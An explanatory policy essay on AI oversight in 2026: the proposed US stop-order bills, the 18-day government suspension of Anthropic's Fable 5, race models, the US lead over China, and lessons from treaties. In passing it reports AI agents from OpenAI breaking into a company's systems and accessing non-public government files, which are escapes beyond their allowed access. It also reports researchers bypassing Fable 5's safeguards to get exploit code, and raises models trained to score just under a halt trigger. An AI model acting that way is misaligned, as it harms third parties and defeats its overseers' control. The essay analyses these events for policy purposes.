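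Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. As of 26 November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, although Lieu wanted it passed before the end of the session. Trahan's office had outlined a revised FRONTIER Act that would let states keep stricter laws, which the original would have overridden, but no bill text had appeared. Either bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

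### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The US government took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026 without needing either bill. Both run on the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, without specific details of the government's concern. It came from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either of two models, on threat of civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report on the letter carried by News Times (2026). The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm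 Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The order did not restrict Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company privately that it now needs an export licence. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, he cited two provisions: a regulation on exports to military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he said he feared such military-intelligence users could deploy the models.

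The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and Anthropic had refused, while Anthropic considered the weakness minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that finding, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

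On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. Four days later he withdrew all the controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. His letter cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for its releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter probably does not explain the reversal by itself, because by Anthropic's account, researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, had judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

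The episode shows that a government can make a leading developer withdraw its main product within hours, even when the company disagrees and is preparing to sell shares. But the order stopped less than it appeared to, because Anthropic could keep training models and its American employees could keep using these two. A company that checked passports could have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans, so a similar order might achieve much less next time.

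The order's legal basis was also weak. People who use Fable 5 receive answers, but never the model's weights or code. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that treating this as an export stretches the Commerce Department's own rules. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser to the department, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not cover chatbot access at all. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law was enough. An American company sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, before any court had settled the question. Anthropic obeyed an order that it might have defeated in court, and a developer with less to fear from the government might have fought it.

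### A stop power the official can ignore or misuse

Lutnick faced very few constraints on how he used the June order, which bound Anthropic. In an 18 June letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House, including Obernolte and Lieu, asked him for his evidence and his criteria for lifting the order. When he relaxed it on 26 June, he reserved the right to change its scope "should circumstances change", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The final letter also reserved a right to reimpose the controls, and Spencer Fane notes that it set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

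An official with this much freedom can use a safety power to punish a company. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to exclude Anthropic. But OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers after a government request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. Outsiders cannot tell whether the main motive for the order was safety or punishment.

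The official can also fail to act. A month after restricting Fable 5 over a disputed weakness, the government learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company. As far as the public record shows, it issued no stop order and let OpenAI decide on the pauses. Export law may not have applied to that case, and a country that relies on whatever statute is available can stop only the models that statute happens to cover.

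During the dispute, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Its objection to this order could be principled, or it could be what any company says when its own product is at stake. A halt under a proper statute would be a much better test of whether developers want to be bound.

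The FRONTIER Act would supply much of that process. The Secretary would have to state what would end the halt and show adequate evidence for the halt in a hearing. The bill would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence, and a successor who did the same could argue that export law still applied. A provisional order could also last 45 days, during which courts could hear only constitutional objections. The Fable 5 restriction lasted 18 days, so a similar one under the bill could end before a judge had examined the evidence.

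The bill also does not require the Secretary to act. He would have to publish his final orders and report every order to Congress, but the section on emergency orders does not require him to publish or report a decision to turn down a referral. Requiring him to answer each referral in writing would at least make inaction visible.

The alternative is a halt that takes effect automatically when a specified event occurs. During most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 triggers a 15-minute halt on American stock exchanges. No official makes that decision, so there is nobody to lobby or suspect of bad motives. The trigger works because everyone can see the index and a short halt does little damage. AI has no comparable index, and a developer could train a model to score just below the trigger.

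As in the earlier example about rigid rules, suppose that stopping a real danger has a value of 10, stopping a harmless model has a value of -3, and 30% of alarms are real. An official stops 50% of the real dangers and 10% of the harmless models, while a crude automatic trigger stops 70% and 30%.

Official: 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.7 × 0.1 × 3 = 1.29

Automatic trigger: 0.3 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.7 × 0.3 × 3 = 1.47

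The trigger does slightly better even though it makes three times as many mistakes with harmless models. The official would do better than the trigger if he stopped more than 56% of the real dangers.

A law could combine the two by letting the trigger impose a short halt and the official lift it. If the official does nothing, the model stays off. Suppose he lifts every mistaken halt quickly, reducing the loss from each from 3 to 0.3, but also wrongly lifts a fifth of the justified ones. The result is 1.62, better than either alone. It falls below the 1.47 from the trigger alone if he wrongly lifts more than about 27% of the justified halts, so the law should make him publish his reasons each time.

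The trigger for an automatic halt should be an event that needs little interpretation, such as a missing test report or a confirmed break-in to somebody else's computers. It shouldn't be the developer's own incident report, because the developer could avoid a halt by not filing one. Confirming a break-in may also depend on the developer. After Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, OpenAI took four days to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible. Unless investigators had access to OpenAI's records, an automatic halt would have had to wait for that conclusion.

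## Whether a rule can hold when rivals are outside it

A government can stop only the developers it has power over, and stopping one achieves little if its customers can move to a competitor that carries on. How much a rule must cover to solve this collective action problem depends on how strong the competitors outside it are.

### Two companies, and a third abroad

Suppose companies A and B have each finished a model before its safeguards are ready. Each can wait for the safeguards or release the model now. The profits below are invented figures in billions of dollars.

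| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 6, B 6 | A 0, B 8 |
| A releases | A 8, B 0 | A 4, B 4 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by releasing. B is in the same position, so both release and each earns 4, although each would earn 6 if both waited.

Now suppose a law fines any company $3bn for releasing early. If B waits, A would earn 8 − 3 = 5 by releasing, which is less than 6, so A waits too. (If each expects the other to defy the law, both will still release, because 4 − 3 = 1 is better than 0. A fine above $4bn would prevent that.)

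If the law covers only A, B releases. A can then earn 0 by waiting or 1 by releasing and paying the fine, so it releases too. The fine was enough to deter A when the law covered both companies, but it no longer is, because B's release raises A's gain from releasing, before the fine, from 2 to 4.

Finally, suppose the law covers A and B but cannot reach company C, which is abroad and releases its model. Let w measure how well C competes, from 0 if it attracts none of A's customers to 1 if it attracts as many as B would. If B waits, A's gain from releasing is:

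(8 − 4w) − (6 − 6w) = 2 + 2w

At w = 0.2, the gain is 2.4 and the fine works. When w is above 0.5, the gain exceeds 3 and the fine fails. A law can therefore hold if it leaves out a weak competitor, but not if it leaves out a strong one.

A large enough fine would make A and B follow the rule whatever C did. But these domestic companies would then lose customers to C, a foreign company, and the government could waive the law.

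### What the race models find

The best-known model of such a race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets 0. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 minus the team's "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

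If two teams know each other's capabilities, the most safety the leader can afford is:

Safety = lead ÷ enmity

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, so winning would be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so the follower has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would overtake. At an enmity of 1, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

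Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. To their surprise, they also found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. This is a reason to be cautious about laws that make developers publish how capable their unreleased models are.

They did not study a rule that covers only some teams, but their assumptions can be extended to such a rule. The table uses a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1.

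| Rule | Who wins | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.2 | 80% |
| Leader must reach 0.3 | Follower | About 0.1 | About 90% |
| Leader must reach 0.8 | Follower | About 0.6 | About 40% |
| Leader must reach 0.8, with two equal followers | One of the followers | 0 | 100% |
| Everyone must reach 0.8 | Leader | Almost 1 | Almost 0% |

A mild rule for the leader alone makes things worse, because the follower can now win by being even less careful than the leader was. A strict rule for the leader alone helps if there is only one follower, because that follower no longer needs to sacrifice much safety. If there are two equal followers, they race each other and abandon safety altogether. When the rule covers everyone, the leader can use its whole lead for extra safety.

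In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues ask whether a regulator should punish all risk-taking or only broken promises. In their model, two companies race for a prize. Reckless development is cheaper and, in the main example, 1.5 times as fast, but a reckless winner may lose everything in a disaster. If the chance of disaster is below one third, the companies earn more when both are reckless. If it is above 78%, they choose caution without any rule.

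Companies' individual and shared interests conflict when the risk of disaster is intermediate. At a 50% chance of disaster, two reckless companies earn about three quarters of what two cautious ones would. But a reckless company facing a cautious one takes the whole prize and earns about 1.5 times what it would if both were cautious, so more companies become reckless.

Punishing every reckless company reduces the danger in this middle range. But when punishment is effective and takes little from the punisher, it also suppresses risk-taking below one third, where the companies benefit from it. Han and colleagues therefore let companies sign a safety agreement, which takes effect only if both sign, and punish only signatories that break it. In much of the middle range, the most successful strategy is to be cautious with other signatories, punish those that cheat, and be reckless towards anyone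 who refuses to sign, so that a company that refuses has nobody to exploit. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing, but if punishment is weak, some companies sign and cheat.

This is good evidence for voluntary agreements with real penalties, at least for moderate risks. The evidence is much weaker for catastrophes, because a disaster in the model destroys only the reckless winner's gains. If the disaster also harmed outsiders by ten times the value of the prize, mutual recklessness would benefit society only when the chance of disaster was below about 3%. A company that refused to sign could then put everyone at risk without penalty.

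Some writers have since disputed whether countries are in this kind of race. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma. A state that built one first might lose control of it or provoke an attack by its rival. In the first table, these risks would reduce the value of releasing alone from 8 to, say, 5. Each side would then prefer to wait if the other did too, so they would need reliable evidence of each other's restraint more than penalties. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to dominance.

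Katzke and Futerman's argument works only if leaders believe that winning is dangerous. President Trump's views seem mixed. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November 2026 he called the technology "almost completely good". But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he also worried that "it may be too super".

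In all these models, the race has a finish line and the distance between competitors is fixed. In reality, followers copy leaders, and governments can slow a foreign rival by denying it computer chips.

### How large the American lead is

At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In September, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's index of several tests with a score of 58. Xiaomi said its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3, ahead of the other open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so the gap between the two countries is largely the same as the gap between closed and open models. But estimates vary with the method. In October 2025, Epoch put the average lag of open-weight models at about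 three months.

A seven-month lead gives the United States some room to slow down, though a seven-month pause could use up all of it. Fable 5 was off the market for 18 days, less than a tenth of the lead. Tests and repairs that take weeks would therefore not use up the lead, but a pause lasting years would require China's cooperation or a much larger lead.

An American developer acting alone cannot use this lead, because its closest competitors are also American. A law that covered all of them would remove that obstacle, which is a strong argument for a national rule even without a treaty.

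The lead could also change during a pause. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers, so a halt to American releases might slow those developers too. But the theft of a model's weights could eliminate the lead overnight. As Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out, nobody can recall weights once they have left the developer's control. An American pause would gain time only until someone published an equally dangerous open-weight model.

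Chips are the main constraint on China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks the country's chip industry is "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the United States still limits China to Nvidia's second-tier H200. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, a move China's government opposed, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up.

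### Would a national slowdown make people less safe?

Bessent argues that American developers need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using. The argument is serious because a country that stopped improving its models might be unable to find and fix security flaws before foreign attackers exploited them. Its developers would also have less influence on how others handle safety, a concern that was part of Anthropic's reason for withdrawing its pause commitment.

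A lead over rivals does much less to protect people from the leading developer's own systems. The best-documented escapes of 2026 happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health statistics site, although a later review found that it had not reached sensitive personal data. The people at risk from a developer's systems may live outside its regulator's jurisdiction.

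The disagreement depends partly on whether the greater danger is a rival's hostile use of AI or developers losing control of their own systems. If it is hostile use, giving up the lead is a serious risk. If it is loss of control, a lead helps only if developers use the extra time to be more careful, and defenders of the lead rarely explain when they would do so. A rule that delayed a model until it passed specified tests would use a few weeks of the lead for safety, while an open-ended halt by one country could use up the whole lead without making the next developer any safer.

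### A treaty that can be tightened

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. At first it required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As scientists found worse damage, governments agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they changed the deadline to 1996.

Members could act this quickly because the protocol has a procedure for adjusting limits on chemicals it already covers. If members cannot reach consensus, two thirds of those voting can decide, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limit normally binds every member six months after official notice, even those that voted against it. In practice, members have adopted these changes by consensus, but a country that expects to lose a vote has good reason to compromise. Adding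 a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

The protocol also put countries that stayed outside at a disadvantage. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members and, later, exporting CFCs to them. Developing countries that joined got ten extra years to comply and money from a fund that richer members paid into. Eventually every country in the United Nations joined.

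All this was easier for ozone because chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs and scientists could detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexplained rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. Satellite images and electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but not what a developer is training there. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would limit training runs and monitor all but small clusters of AI chips. As training methods improve, smaller hidden clusters would become a bigger problem.

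Restricting chip sales could serve the same purpose as the protocol's trade restrictions, since a handful of countries control the supply of the most advanced chips. Under a similar AI treaty, a country could buy them if it accepted safety limits and inspections. Under current American controls, Chinese developers would not become eligible by improving their safety practices. In November, the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology and its supply chains, according to The National. That group might one day set conditions for access, but its members have promised to protect the technology without agreeing to limit it.

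### Treaties that members can leave

North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it owed only the one remaining day of notice. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after the country's first nuclear test, in October 2006, too late to prevent it from getting a bomb.

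An AI treaty would have the same weakness if a member could announce its departure and finish a dangerous model before anyone responded. Penalties for leaving should therefore start automatically when a member gives notice, for example with a halt to chip sales. Still, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the NPT in more than fifty years. An exit clause may even persuade cautious governments to join.

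The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, which freed both countries from its limits without either having to withdraw. It had never covered China, which was expanding its arsenal and refused to join talks on a successor. When Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in November, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, KJZZ reports.

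| | Montreal Protocol | NPT | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| How members check compliance | National reports, with scientists measuring the air | International inspectors | Data exchanges and inspections |
| How a member can leave | One year's notice | Three months' notice and a stated reason | Three months' notice, or by waiting for the treaty to expire |
| What outsiders face | Trade restrictions | Limits on nuclear supplies, with exceptions such as India | Nothing |

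For AI, the Montreal Protocol is the best model for dealing with outsiders and updating limits, while arms control is a more useful model for verification. Inspections can work between rivals, but only while both governments want them, as New START shows.

### What developers have asked for

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, proposed outside evaluators inside each developer, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, which it could do without its competitors. Sam Altman agreed that developers should pace the frontier, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" also called for coordinated restraint.

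Such coordination could be illegal without the government's help, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to delay products. A government-approved scheme would solve that problem and could also cover companies that declined to join. A company risks little by supporting coordination before anyone proposes terms, so these endorsements are weak evidence of what each would accept.

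The White House accord does not address the pace of development, but its signatories now have common deadlines. The White House said after a meeting on 3 December that the signatories would hire external auditors by the end of the month and have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). They also promised to publish a timetable for technical controls that stop models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways.

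### What governments have agreed

In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides would also exchange methods for testing models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the arrangement includes no commitment to slow development.

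The incident channel would still be useful. If an AI agent broke into a foreign network by accident, the break-in could look like a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But the China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to Bessent. VOA reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On 20 November Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Xi has called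 for cooperation to keep AI under human control. These statements make later negotiations easier, but so far they include no rule that a developer could break.

The US administration objects to international regulation mainly because it fears that limits would waste the technology's potential and lose the United States its lead. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that, before the G20 summit in Miami in December, American officials planned to urge other members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Fear of losing the lead is a good reason to reject a treaty that China could ignore, but not to reject one that bound both countries and let each check the other, since such a treaty could preserve the lead. Trump's promise of joint guardrails suggests that he accepts this at least in principle.

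Domestic politics may also weaken the objections. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and in a September poll 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Some Republicans have also backed proposals to slow its development.

The United Nations heard a call for an international AI regulator in September, the same month that Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council. The UN's next steps are an informal meeting of the General Assembly on 15 December and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027, neither of which can bind a developer. If the Security Council tried to create a regulator with binding powers, the United States, China or Russia could veto it.

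Britain is trying to form a smaller group. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's G20 presidency to negotiate an AI safety "pact" in time for a summit in Manchester in November 2027. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays a Politico report, quotes an unnamed official who calls the approach almost a coalition of the willing. Few people know what the pact would contain, and it would cover the leading developers only if the United States and China approved it. Without them, the other members could still set common conditions for selling AI in their markets. A developer would have to decide whether those customers were worth the delay of meeting the conditions, and could keep training models at home in the meantime.
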